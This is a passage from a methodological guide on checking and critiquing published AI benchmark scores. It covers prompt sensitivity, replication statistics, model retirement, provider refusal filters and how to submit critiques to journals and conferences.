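For the whole-exam figure in the bottom row, Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but the 45th fits the other figures. Martínez estimates that about 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below 298, GPT-4's score. So out of every 100 first-timers, 69 pass, and 31 of those 69, or 45%, score lower than GPT-4. The 48th percentile is Martínez's figure for a score of 300.

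The 15th percentile for essays is less certain. Martínez calculated it by excluding everyone with an essay score below 135, as if they had all failed. But some people with weak essays pass because they do well on the multiple-choice questions, and including them would raise GPT-4's percentile somewhat.

Martínez then checked the score itself. The multiple-choice questions were available to buy, and the original paper described the method in detail. Over 50 runs, GPT-4 averaged 75.6% correct, against 75.7% in the original, so the multiple-choice half of the score held up.

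The essay score was harder to check. The original researchers, some of them lawyers, had graded GPT-4's essays by comparing them with "representative good answers" published by the state of Maryland, whose own scores are unknown. Official graders use a detailed guide for each question, are trained, and first grade 30 practice essays to make sure they agree. The researchers reported none of this, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. They later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, who gave marks that were as high or higher, but those lawyers apparently had no official guide either. Martínez could list these departures from the official procedure but could not say what score trained graders would have given.

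GPT-4 scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, so the graders would have had to be extremely generous to turn a fail into a pass. But if they were generous by only nine points, GPT-4's essays fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time test takers to the 24th. Martínez's evidence is therefore a good reason to correct the "top 10%" claim, but not to doubt that GPT-4 passed. The correction required only public data and a few stated assumptions.

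### Rerunning public items

If the test is public and the model is available, a critic can rerun the test. The usual obstacle is that the original evaluators did not say how they ran it. Reuel and colleagues looked at 5,079 published results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found that 98% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed for a rerun.

A model's score can vary widely with the prompt. Meta reported that Llama-2-13B scored 29% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but did not publish the prompts. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) got 7% when the model answered directly and 43% when the prompt told it to reason step by step. From the first result alone, they might have accused Meta of inflating the score fourfold, and from the second alone, they might have concluded that Meta had understated its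 model's ability.

Battle and Gollapudi used only about 15% of the test questions, and they ran the chat version of the model, which may not be the version that produced Meta's figure. Still, the gaps are too wide to be due to chance. They also tried 60 variations on the opening instructions, such as "You are an expert mathematician" and "This will be fun!" On 100 questions, scores ranged only from 0.41 to 0.49 with step-by-step reasoning, and from 0.07 to 0.08 without it. The instruction to reason affected the score far more than the rest of the wording, so it is the first thing to ask about.

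Sometimes a critic can work out the missing prompt from the score. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, compared two common ways of asking the science questions in a benchmark called ARC. In one, the prompt lists the lettered options and the model picks a letter. In the other, the prompt omits the options, and the software checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation. Mixtral-8x7B scored 81.3% with the list and 56.7% without it, while the older GPT-NeoX-20B did better without it. Only the version with the list gave scores consistent with the published ones, so Biderman and colleagues inferred that the developers had used it, though they could find no document confirming this. The inference is reasonable when the candid prompts' scores are 25 points apart, but when they are two points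 apart, several set-ups will match the published score and the method can't distinguish between them.

For agents, the scaffold is a bigger problem than the prompt. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. For open models, the company hosting the model also matters. When Epoch ran one test through many hosts, some returned empty or cut-off answers, and one ignored the reasoning-effort setting.

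A critic's own software can also be at fault. Epoch AI found that some older models scored about 15% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. The software had marked answers wrong because the models had not put them in the required form. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) withdrew an earlier finding that models from two Chinese developers were inaccessible. The most likely cause was a 60-second time limit in Sarkar's own program, which recorded slow answers as failed connections. Before publishing a low score, a critic should read some of the raw answers and check that the same software can reproduce an undisputed score.

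### Varying the prompt

A single rerun can mislead, so it is better to run many reasonable prompts and report the range of scores. A published score inside that range is plausible. If the published score is far above anything the critic can get, the authors either used a method they haven't described, such as giving the model extra tries, or made a mistake.

The width of the range depends on the test. Martínez asked GPT-4 the bar exam's multiple-choice questions in two further ways. It got 70.9% right when the only instruction was "Please answer the following question", and 79.5% when the prompt included several worked examples and a detailed format. Among first-time test-takers, those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles. The range is often narrower for newer models on simple tests. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and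 Benchmarking*, found accuracy between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompts on MMLU. Epoch tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures and got averages between 74% and 80%, but repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much.

Some of the variation comes from the scoring. Hua and colleagues gave seven models 12 differently worded prompts on each of six benchmarks. With a rigid scoring method, the model Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% on ARC. When a second language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell from 28 points to half a point. People who checked a sample of the answers mostly agreed with the judge. A wide range may therefore come partly from the critic's scoring method, so it is worth scoring the same answers in a second way before blaming the prompt.

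When a model judges the answers, the critic should vary the judge too. Messing examined a safety test in which three models judged whether answers were acceptable. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and disagreement between judges about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. A critic who tried 50 prompts with one judge on that test would have found a narrow range of results and missed most of the uncertainty.

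### Writing new items of the same kind

If the original questions are private, the critic has to write or find new ones. This is also the natural method when the critic suspects that a model has memorised a public test. But the new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones.

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, tested whether models do better on SWE-bench Verified than on similar software faults from outside the benchmark. They paired each of 199 benchmark tasks with another fault from the same software project. Developers had fixed the two within a year of each other, and the descriptions and fixes were of similar size. They chose all the pairs before looking at any model's answers. The model then had three guesses at which files needed changing. After discarding every pair in which either description gave the answer away, and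 one in which both tasks came from the same fault, they had 100 pairs left.

GPT-4.1 succeeded on 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the matched ones. The 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from 3 points in the matched tasks' favour to 23 in the benchmark's, so even a ten-point gap was inconclusive. It would have taken about 170 usable pairs for the interval around a gap of that size to exclude zero. Even a clear gap could have arisen either because the model had seen the benchmark tasks in training or because those tasks were easier, since people selected them for their clear descriptions.

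Yang and colleagues could match tasks closely because the original tasks were public. A critic of a hidden test has only the paper's description and perhaps an example. But if the paper reports scores for several models, the critic can run all of them on the new questions. If every model scores about eight points lower than in the paper, the new questions are probably harder. If only one model's score drops that much and the others stay about the same, harder questions don't explain the drop well, and memorisation or special treatment of that model becomes more likely.

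### What a failed replication proves

In a hypothetical example, a paper reports that a model scored 86% on 500 hidden questions. A critic writes 400 new questions of the same kind, runs the same model on them with many prompts, and gets 78% on average. The critic wants to know whether the eight-point gap is evidence of an error.

The usual calculation accounts only for sampling error, the chance variation in which questions ended up on each test. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 1.55 points for the paper's score and 2.07 for the critic's. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 2.6 points here. The eight-point gap is 3.1 times this combined error (*z* = 3.1). If both tests measured the same ability equally well, a gap at least this big would occur about once in 500 comparisons.

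But the critic doesn't know the original prompt, which may have suited the model better or worse than the average prompt, and the new questions may be harder or easier as a set. If scores vary between reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of four points, and the difference in difficulty adds a standard deviation of three points, the standard error of the gap rises to √(2.6² + 4² + 3²) = 5.6 points and *z* falls to 1.4. A gap at least this large would occur about once in six comparisons even if nobody had made a mistake.

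| Allowance for the unknown prompt | Allowance for question difficulty | Standard error of the gap | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.6 points | 3.1 |
| None | 3 points | 4.0 points | 2.0 |
| 1 point | 3 points | 4.1 points | 2.0 |
| 4 points | 3 points | 5.6 points | 1.4 |

The verdict depends on the allowances, so the critic has to defend them. An allowance of four points is generous for a recent model on a multiple-choice test, judging by Messing's results and those of Hua and colleagues. It may be too small for an older model or a test with rigid scoring. The best approach is to publish a table like this one and let readers choose which allowance to apply.

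Writing more questions would not help much. Even with an unlimited supply, *z* would rise only to 1.5, because most of the uncertainty does not depend on the number of questions. Messing argues more generally that variation from prompts and judges does not shrink as a test grows, so a margin of error that ignores it becomes more misleading on larger tests. The authors could help far more by disclosing one prompt. If the critic used it and still got 78%, *z* would rise to 2.0, the level researchers usually treat as significant.

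The calculation so far assumes that the authors chose their prompt without regard to the score. Suppose instead that they tried 20 prompts and reported the best result. The best of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the middle, which is 7.5 points here. A model whose average score is 78.5% would then be expected to produce a headline of 86%, and almost the whole gap would disappear. The 86% would be a real score that the model really got. The fault would be in the reporting, because a reader would take it for typical performance. (With a standard deviation of one point between prompts, the lift would be only 1.9 points and would explain little.)

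So a failed replication like this one neither proves nor rules out a mistake by the original authors. With the larger allowances, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −3 to 19 points, so the original score could be fair or far too high. The critic can say that the model averaged 78% on comparable questions with ordinary prompts, which may be more useful than the disputed number to someone deciding whether to use the model. The critic would need more evidence to say that the published score is wrong.

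The best further evidence is an explanation of why the published scores are too high, which is much harder to dismiss than a lower score. Fazekas and Kovács describe one such case, in which several groups had reported nearly perfect predictions of premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. Other researchers rebuilt the methods and found that in 11 papers, information from the test data had leaked into training. Researchers in San Diego tried something similar with Google's chip-design method, and a later section describes the long argument over whether their version was faithful.

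### How often independent scores agree

The best direct comparison suggests that published scores are not usually inflated, at least for one simple test. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared Epoch's GPQA Diamond score with the published one. GPT-5, for example, scored 85.7% in OpenAI's evaluation and 84.5% in Epoch's, while DeepSeek R1 scored 71.5% in its developer's evaluation and 71.7% in Epoch's. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the eight gaps was statistically significant. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

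The comparison could have missed small exaggerations. Epoch's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so a published score had to be roughly four to six points out before the test would flag it. Much of that margin allows for luck in the choice of questions, which is not needed here because both sides used the same 198. Of the seven scores that came from the developers themselves, six were higher than Epoch's, though only by about a point on average over the seven. (The eighth, for Mistral Large, came from a third party whose result the company had endorsed.)

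There are exceptions. Anthropic claimed 65% on the same test for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of three points. Epoch attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't tell which, because evaluators often don't disclose their prompt and temperature. A later section covers Epoch's rerun of OpenAI's o3 on a mathematics test, which also produced a score well below the company's.

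A critic who reruns a well-known public multiple-choice test and gets a much lower score than a major developer reported should first suspect a problem with the rerun. That presumption is weaker for agents, because the scaffold can change a score by more than ten points. None of this evidence covers private tests.

### Retired models and provider safeguards

Any method that involves a rerun needs access to the model, and that access can disappear quickly. In a paper published in September 2026, Sarkar tried to query all 15 models named in a study whose measurements dated from 30 May to 11 June. By 17 August, the provider had retired ten of them, including four of the eight in the main results. They were open models, so someone with enough hardware could probably still run downloaded copies, but not on the provider's system and settings. Closed models don't offer this alternative because outsiders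 can't download them.

Sarkar could still check part of the study because the program had saved 293 raw outputs. The study had asked models to pick out the labelled parts of a prompt. Sarkar compared the saved outputs with the prompts and found that roughly one in five of the parts that a model reported as labelled had no such label. After July, nobody could have discovered this about the retired models from the summary tables alone. A critic who plans to rerun a test should therefore do so as soon as doubts arise, save every answer and record the date.

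Some models are never available to outside researchers. When Meta's researchers compared the first Llama model with Google's PaLM, they had to copy PaLM's scores from Google's report, as Biderman and colleagues note. A critic of published results for such a model can check the arithmetic and the choice of comparison, but can't rerun the evaluation.

Even an available model may not answer every test question. In June 2026, several organisations tried to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic had put software in front of the model to flag questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, testers who used Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal when a question was flagged. They could count it as a failure or send the question to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus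 automatically, sometimes in the middle of a task. One of these apps recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so a tester who didn't search the logs could have credited Fable 5 with work by Opus.

The testing company Vals AI published results both with Opus answering the questions that Fable 5 refused and with refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's GPQA Diamond score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. Both scores are correct, but neither measures how well Fable 5 itself can answer all the questions. Leaving out the refused questions doesn't fully solve the problem, since those that remain are a different and possibly easier test. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, sensibly compared other models on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those tasks, close to the 23.8% for GPT-5.5.

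Opus passed 17.6% of the tasks it took over, and the combined pass rate was 22.0%. These figures are consistent only if Opus took over about 15% of the tasks, yet the evaluators reported that Fable 5 had refused about 35%. The figures probably cover different sets of tasks, but a critic would need the logs to be sure.

Anthropic can adjust the safeguards at any time, so two honest testers could get different scores if they ran their tests a month apart. The company also required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a private test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its official evaluation on those terms. It said it would publish a score if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

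## Submitting the critique to a journal or conference

A critic who has evidence against a published claim can send the journal a formal comment. If the editor accepts it, the comment usually appears with a link to the paper and a reply from the authors. Journals differ widely in what they accept. One political science journal allows comments eight times as long as one publisher of medical journals does, so critics should read the rules before writing.

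### From first contact to publication

The first step is to write to the authors. *Nature* and many other Springer Nature journals call a formal comment a Matters Arising article, though their limits can differ. In 2024, one of these journals, BMC Agriculture, strongly encouraged critics on its *Matters Arising* page to contact the authors first, because this often clears up a simple misunderstanding. JIS, a Brazilian computing journal, requires critics to attach their correspondence with the authors or say in the cover letter that they could not reach them. A dated request for the materials will do, even if nobody answered it.

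The critic then submits the comment the way the journal prefers. Nature Portfolio takes Matters Arising articles only through its online system, while BMC Agriculture asks for them by email. The Canadian Medical Association Journal takes letters through a tab on the article's web page, but its *Submitting a letter to the editor* rules out anonymous letters. An AI company employee who knows of a flaw and needs to stay anonymous would have to find another way to raise it.

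Next, an editor decides whether the comment deserves a review. At the American Journal of Political Science (AJPS), which opened a section for comments in March 2026, editors first consider whether the critic has found only a small mistake, such as a mislabelled variable or a coding error. If so, they may reject the comment and invite the original paper's authors to submit a correction (Reiter and Berinsky, 2026, *New AJPS Correspondence and Corrections Policies*). The error is then fixed without a long exchange, though the critic doesn't get a publication.

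Editors also screen letters because language models have made them easy to write. *The crisis of manufactured scholarship*, from June 2026, recommends that medical journals flag anyone who has published ten or more letters in a year. JMIR Publications, a publisher of digital-health journals, strongly discourages using generative AI to prepare letters, even to find faults in a paper's methods, and requires critics who use it to follow its disclosure rules. This policy matters for critics of AI evaluations, who may well have used models to look for errors in answer keys.

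If the comment passes this screening, the editor normally sends it to the original authors. At BMC Agriculture, they must keep it confidential and may use it only to prepare their reply. JMIR gives authors four weeks to reply or decline, and can publish the letter without a reply. It does not invite the critic to respond to the reply, so the critic has to answer likely objections in the letter itself. The American Economic Review sends an authors' reply to the critic and generally to other reviewers, but its *Editorial Policy* gives authors no automatic right to have a reply published.

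Authors who see a comment at this stage may also influence whether it appears. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises editors, describes a case in which an unnamed journal rejected a comment after peer review, under a policy that allowed the original article's author to be one of the reviewers. When the materials are private, only the authors know whether the critic guessed the prompt correctly. Editors therefore need to hear from them, but should not count their opinion as an independent review.

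The journal may then send the comment to outside referees. AJPS does this with every comment that its editors don't reject at once. The Canadian journal usually doesn't, but it may consult an expert on a statistical point. AJPS prints an accepted comment in the same issue as the authors' response. BMC Agriculture considers an appeal against a rejection only when its editors have overlooked an important scientific point.

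The American Economic Association adopted a middle course in January 2025. Its general-interest journals reserve formal publication for comments that add something substantial and new. An editor can post a lesser comment on the article's web page as an "e-comment", with an "e-reply" from the authors, or the two sides can write a joint "e-amendment". An e-amendment would suit a dispute over a missing prompt or model version, where the authors have the information and the critic knows why it matters. According to AEA's *Comments on Articles Published in the AER*, the association also closed an older feature that let members post informal comments directly, because members had posted only two in 2024 across all its journals.

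In April 2023, *Science* replaced Technical Comments with eLetters, which it posts quickly on the paper's page. Under the old process, referees reviewed both the Technical Comment and the authors' response. In 2019–20, comments were limited to 1,000 words and had to be submitted within three months of the paper's publication (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022, *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*). The journal's editors considered this process too slow for the digital age (Thorp, Vinson and Yeston, 2023, *Strengthening the scientific record*). They also warned that an eLetter does not correct the scientific record. A critic who has found an error that affects a paper's accuracy should report it to the editors, who can issue a correction or a retraction.

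| Route | Length | Deadline | Who sees it before publication | Authors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matters Arising at BMC Agriculture | Ideally up to 1,200 words | None stated, but should be "timely" | Editors, authors, sometimes referees | Only if it adds to the debate |
| *Science* eLetter | "Brief" in 2019–20 | None stated in 2019–20 | No outside referees | Another eLetter |
| Letter to JMIR Publications | 500 words, 5 references, no figures or tables | 6 months, with rare exceptions | Staff and authors, usually no referees | 500 words within 4 weeks |
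| Formal comment at American Economic Review | None stated | None stated | Coeditor, usually the authors and other referees | No automatic right |
| e-comment at the same journal | None stated | None stated | Coeditor, authors, possibly referees | e-reply or joint e-amendment |
| Correspondence at AJPS | 4,000 words | "Recently published" papers only | Editors, then outside referees | 2,000 words, in the same issue |

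### How often journals publish critiques

Hardwicke and colleagues' survey covers the 15 journals with the highest impact factors in each of 22 fields, 330 in all. Around the end of 2019, 207 of the journals (63%) accepted critiques of some kind, according to their instructions to authors. All 15 journals in clinical medicine did, compared with seven of the 15 in computer science and two of the 15 in mathematics. The median length limit was 1,000 words, and the median deadline was 12 weeks after publication. The strictest limits were 175 words, at the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and two weeks, at *The Lancet*.

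Those medians cover only the journals that gave a number. The 207 journals offered 250 ways to submit a critique, and 49 of these had a deadline in weeks or months. For 167, the instructions did not mention a deadline. A critic who thinks it is too late can therefore still ask the editor.

Hardwicke and colleagues then randomly selected 2,066 research articles from 2018, ten from nearly every journal that accepted critiques, and checked each article's web page for a link to a critique. They found links on 39 pages (1.9%). The share was 13% in clinical medicine, but none of the 70 computer science articles had a link. Because some journals may publish critiques without linking to them, the researchers also counted the critiques in a similar sample and found that they made up 5.6% of the items.

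The 39 articles received 58 critiques, with a median length of 251 words. Fifty-one of the critiques included no new data or analysis. The authors replied to 44 critiques and maintained in 41 of the replies that their conclusions were unchanged. Two critiques led to a correction.

Hardwicke and colleagues write that authors seemed "almost entirely immune" to criticism. The numbers are discouraging, but the study did not assess whether the authors' replies were right, and 45 of the 58 critiques questioned an interpretation, on which reasonable people can differ. The sample also excluded retracted articles, so it would have missed any critique that led to a retraction. There is little later evidence. *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique* reports a brief survey of psychology journals and finds that they also generally restricted commentaries. It suggests that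 editors may resist critiques that question their own decision to accept a paper.

### Why twelve weeks is too short for a rebuilt test

Suppose a critic reads a paper on the day it appears and asks for the test questions within a week. The authors get four weeks to answer and two more after a reminder, which takes the critic to the end of week seven. With no reply, two experts start writing 400 new questions. If each writes five good questions per working day, they finish in week 15. A 12-week deadline for submitting a comment has by then passed, and the critic still has to run the model, mark the answers and write the comment.

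A critic who has no new evidence to collect can meet a short deadline more easily. The critique of Google Health's breast-screening paper reached *Nature* about a month after the paper came out, but it was about missing information and involved no new test. Hardwicke and colleagues argue that deadlines have no scientific justification, since someone can discover an important flaw at any time, and suggest that editors judge each critique on its merits.

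Some journals allow more time. At the time of the survey, *Neurology* waived its eight-week limit for critiques that identified possible errors in data or analysis. JMIR makes rare exceptions to its six-month limit for problems that threaten a paper's validity, and JIS allows 24 months. If the deadline is firm, the critic can submit a short comment based on the published numbers and release the rebuilt test later as a preprint. A preprint can also include the figures, tables and supplements that JMIR bans from letters, and the letter can cite it as one of its five references.

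The critic should run the original model immediately, whatever the journal's deadline. Providers can retire a model within weeks, as Sarkar found, and a journal may not accept results from a newer one. BMC Agriculture, for example, wants comments to rely on what people knew when the paper appeared, and excludes later developments. That rule is fair to authors, who should not have to answer for models that did not exist, but it could be a problem for a critic whose only evidence comes from a replacement model.

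### Machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning researchers prefer conferences to journals, and the largest conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, generally have no comparable procedure. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that this is because conferences have no standing editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and no routine way to attach an erratum. Only the authors can withdraw a paper, and they rarely do, even when they admit a mistake.

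ICLR lets researchers post public comments on its review site, but few people see them and no independent expert checks them. Other critics use blogs or social media, where the number of followers can matter more than the evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a researcher who found that the inventors of a new training method had compared it with a badly tuned rival. The researcher expected no credit for writing a paper about this and documented it only on Twitter. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers, whose paper has nearly 14,000 citations. One of the paper's two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but readers have to piece this together from comments scattered online.

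Some of this evidence is anecdotal, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and several of their examples come from disputes in which they took part. Conferences on language research are a partial exception, because the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) allows authors to post corrected versions of their papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which identified nearly 300 papers with fabricated references at ACL's conferences in 2024 and 2025, recommends encouraging authors to use this option. A critic can ask for a correction, but authors don't have to make one.

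### The proposal for a "Refutations and Critiques" track

Schaeffer and colleagues want the big conferences to open a separate track for papers that challenge earlier work. They doubt that stricter peer review could prevent the errors. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, about ten times the number it received less than a decade earlier. Its unpaid reviewers have only a few weeks, while a critic can spend much longer on one paper.

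The track would have its own reviewing standards, and the conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it challenged. Reviewers would look for rigorous evidence that they could assess themselves, an objection to something central in the original paper, and a constructive tone. They would also favor critiques of influential work. The original authors could respond during the review. The track's name is deliberately broader than "reproducibility" because an experiment can be reproducible and still not support its authors' conclusion.

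One objection to a dedicated track for critiques is that the main tracks already publish good ones, including one that won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that such papers are harder to get accepted, because reviewers often don't care about the work being criticized and occasionally have ties to it. This is plausible, but they offer little evidence beyond individual cases. Another objection is that a dedicated track would encourage nit-picking and personal feuds. They take this seriously and rely on the reviewing standards and the criticized authors' right to respond to limit it.

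Schaeffer and colleagues also accept that a refutation can be wrong. In one of their examples, researchers reported that a method for protecting image classifiers from attack did not work, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. To catch such mistakes, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest strict reviewing, possibly with several rounds of exchange between the critics and their reviewers, and a special role for the original authors. These measures would help less with a private evaluation, because neither the critics nor the reviewers can see what the original authors did unless those authors agree to show them. The sample critique that accompanies the proposal reanalyses an ICLR paper using that paper's own code, which a critic of a closed evaluation would not have.

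A conference track for critiques would also leave the original paper unchanged. It would make a critique easier to find and give it the authority of peer review, but the conference would still need a separate rule to issue a correction or compel a withdrawal.

NeurIPS published the proposal, *Position*, in its 2025 proceedings, but no major conference appears to have opened a "Refutations and Critiques" track by December 2026. The closest is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, long the main venue for reproducibility studies, which NeurIPS 2026 has made an official track on a trial basis. The track aims to promote the reproducibility, replicability and generalizability of published claims, according to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. It suits a critic who has rebuilt a test, but it's less clear that it would suit one who accepts the numbers and disputes only what they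 mean. In statistics, *A Case for a "Refutations and Critiques" Track in Statistics Journals* (Li, 2025) describes serious errors in the proofs of two published papers and proposes a similar track on a preprint server.

### What a critique can claim, and how to word it

A critic of a closed evaluation often can't prove an error, and a comment that claims to have proved one is easy for the authors to rebut. It helps to decide whether the complaint is that the result is wrong, that the conclusion doesn't follow from the result, or that the result can't be checked, because each needs different evidence and a different remedy.

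A critic who says a result is wrong needs proof that someone else can verify, such as a faulty answer key or a score that the stated number of questions could not produce. The remedy is a correction, or a retraction if the main finding depends on the error. The critic should usually report the error directly to the editor, since BMC Agriculture and AJPS both treat simple errors separately from comments. If the score is impossible, the critic should first ask the authors whether the number or the description of the test is wrong.

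"This does not follow" means that the results may be right but do not support the conclusion. Martínez's critique of GPT-4's bar exam result was mostly of this kind. Martínez also questioned how the essays had been graded, but mainly disputed the claim that a score of 298 was around the top 10% of test takers. The usual remedy is a comment, which lets readers weigh both arguments. If the overstatement is in one sentence of the abstract, the critic should quote it and suggest a replacement, such as "GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile of February test takers, many of whom had failed before." The authors may accept a new sentence even if they would reject a broader criticism.

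A critic who writes "this cannot be checked", as Haibe-Kains and colleagues did in effect about Google's paper, is saying only that readers lack something they need to judge the claim. The remedy is an addendum with the missing details, or controlled access if the authors can't publish them. If the authors promised data in the paper but have not supplied it, the critic can also ask the journal to correct the promise. *Science* requires authors to make the data behind their results public, so a critic there can cite the journal's own rule. An e-comment is more realistic at the American Economic Review, which would probably not publish such a complaint as a formal comment because it requires a contribution beyond what readers could learn from the original article. JMIR accepts letters that raise "critical questions", so a well-chosen request for information could qualify.

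Some claims are too vague to check, even with all the data. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's complaint about InstaHide, a method for keeping training data private. Its inventors never defined "private", so nobody could write a paper showing that the method was broken. A paper that credits a model with "expert-level reasoning" without saying which experts or what test has the same problem. The critic should ask for a definition before running any experiments.

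In the earlier hypothetical case, a model scored 86% on hidden questions and 78% on the critic's new ones. The critic could write: "The model averaged 78% on 400 new questions of the same kind. We do not know the original prompt. A difference in prompts may explain the lower score, so we ask the authors to publish theirs." Claiming that the published score is inflated would go beyond the evidence. It also helps to say in advance how the original prompt could change the critic's conclusion. If using it raises the score on the new questions to about 86%, the critic has no remaining reason to doubt the result. If the score stays at 78%, the case for an error is stronger, though the new questions may still be harder.

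A comment that makes several complaints should number them and state the remedy for each, so that the authors can't answer only the weakest and appear to have answered them all. In a 500-word letter, it's better to leave the weakest out. The critic should not suggest that the authors are hiding something. The Canadian journal does not post letters that accuse anyone of misconduct, and JMIR handles such allegations through a separate address. An unanswered request is also poor evidence of misconduct, since most of the authors Gabelica and colleagues contacted never answered. The comment can report what the critic asked for, the date of the request, and what the authors sent.

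## Judging the authors' reply: rebuttal, delay and deflection

Authors who receive a critique usually stand by their paper. In 41 of the 44 replies in Hardwicke and colleagues' survey, the authors maintained that their conclusions were unchanged. Some of them were surely right, but readers can tell which only from the content of their replies. Six kinds of reply are common in disputes over AI evaluations, and any of them can be a good answer or fail to address the critic's point.

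| Reply | Sound when | A deflection when | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You did not run it as we did" | The authors name the difference and show how far it moves the score | They keep their method secret and name nothing | Which difference, and how many points is it worth? |
| "Our conclusions are unchanged" | They redo the analysis without the disputed part | They repeat the conclusion with no new numbers | What is left without the disputed results? |
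| "Newer models do better" | The claim was about AI in general, and they update it | The claim was about one model | Was the published score right for that model? |
| "The critic is biased" or "not peer reviewed" | The objection rests on the critic's word | Anyone can check the objection | Would it hold if a stranger had made it? |
| "We have released some of it" | The release covers the disputed point | It covers something else | Can an outsider now recheck the disputed number? |
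| Silence | The authors need time or permission, or never got the message | A one-line answer would do | What are they waiting for? |

### When the method is secret

Critics often run the test differently, and Biderman and colleagues found that changing the prompt alone can move a score by 25 points.

Authors who keep their method secret can object to any failed replication by saying it used a different prompt, whether their own score was right or wrong, so the objection gives readers little reason to believe the score. Authors who make it are also admitting that their result depends on the prompt. If a model scores 86% only with one particular prompt, people who plan to use a different one should know that.

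The authors can make a much better case without revealing the prompt. Take the earlier hypothetical model, which scored 86% on 500 hidden questions and averaged 78% on a critic's 400 new ones. The critic has published the prompts, so the authors can try a typical one on the hidden questions. If the score drops to about 78%, the prompt explains the gap and the authors were right to object, though the paper should now mention how much the wording matters. If the score stays near 86%, the prompt isn't the reason, and either the critic's questions may be harder or the model may have seen the hidden ones in training. The authors can also run their secret prompt on the critic's questions, since each run reveals only a score. Readers still have to trust the authors' figures unless a neutral party does the runs, but if the authors neither name a difference nor offer such a test, their reply deserves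 little weight.

Critics who have the original materials can answer in advance the objection that they ran the test differently. The AEA Data Editor's *Guidance on how to prepare a comment based on a replication* advises economists to start by reproducing the original article. A critic who first reproduces the published number and then changes one thing has already run the test as the authors did.

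### GPT-3 and reasoning by analogy

Critics were able to do this in a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave the model and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, the same analogy puzzles. In a typical one, a b c d becomes a b c e, and the solver must say what i j k l becomes. Most people answer i j k m. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most kinds of letter puzzle. The published version, in *Nature Human Behaviour*, credited GPT-3 with "a very general capacity" to find such patterns and apply them to new cases.

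Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar puzzles in training. They shuffled the alphabet, gave the new order in the prompt, and wrote puzzles that required moving two places along it instead of one. They used the original code and the same version of GPT-3. GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six kinds of puzzle. On the other two, which required only deleting or rearranging letters, it did about as well as before.

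Hodel and West showed these results to Webb, who expected people to find the new puzzles much harder too. This was a good objection because it was specific enough to test. They gave the puzzles to 121 students at the University of Washington, with instructions adapted from Webb's, and the students' accuracy stayed high.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) then replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attributing the errors to counting. They argued that using a shuffled alphabet requires a model to work out each letter's position in a list, which language models do badly. They tested a later model, GPT-4, which did worse than people on its own but about as well when it could write and run code to find the positions.

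The counting explanation is plausible, but the published methods are detailed enough for readers to see a problem with the test, which is that code wasn't the only difference between the two versions of GPT-4. The version without code was told to give only the answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length first, which may have helped by itself. The counting explanation does get some support from ten puzzles of one kind, where GPT-4 used code to measure the gap between letters only once and solved only that puzzle. But even if counting explains GPT-4's failures, the original claim was about GPT-3, which the reply did not test.

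Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, first repeated the GPT-3 letter test and got similar scores, which left little reason to doubt the original measurement. Their further tests cast some doubt on the counting explanation, because with a shuffled alphabet the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one, but their scores on simple puzzles still fell sharply.

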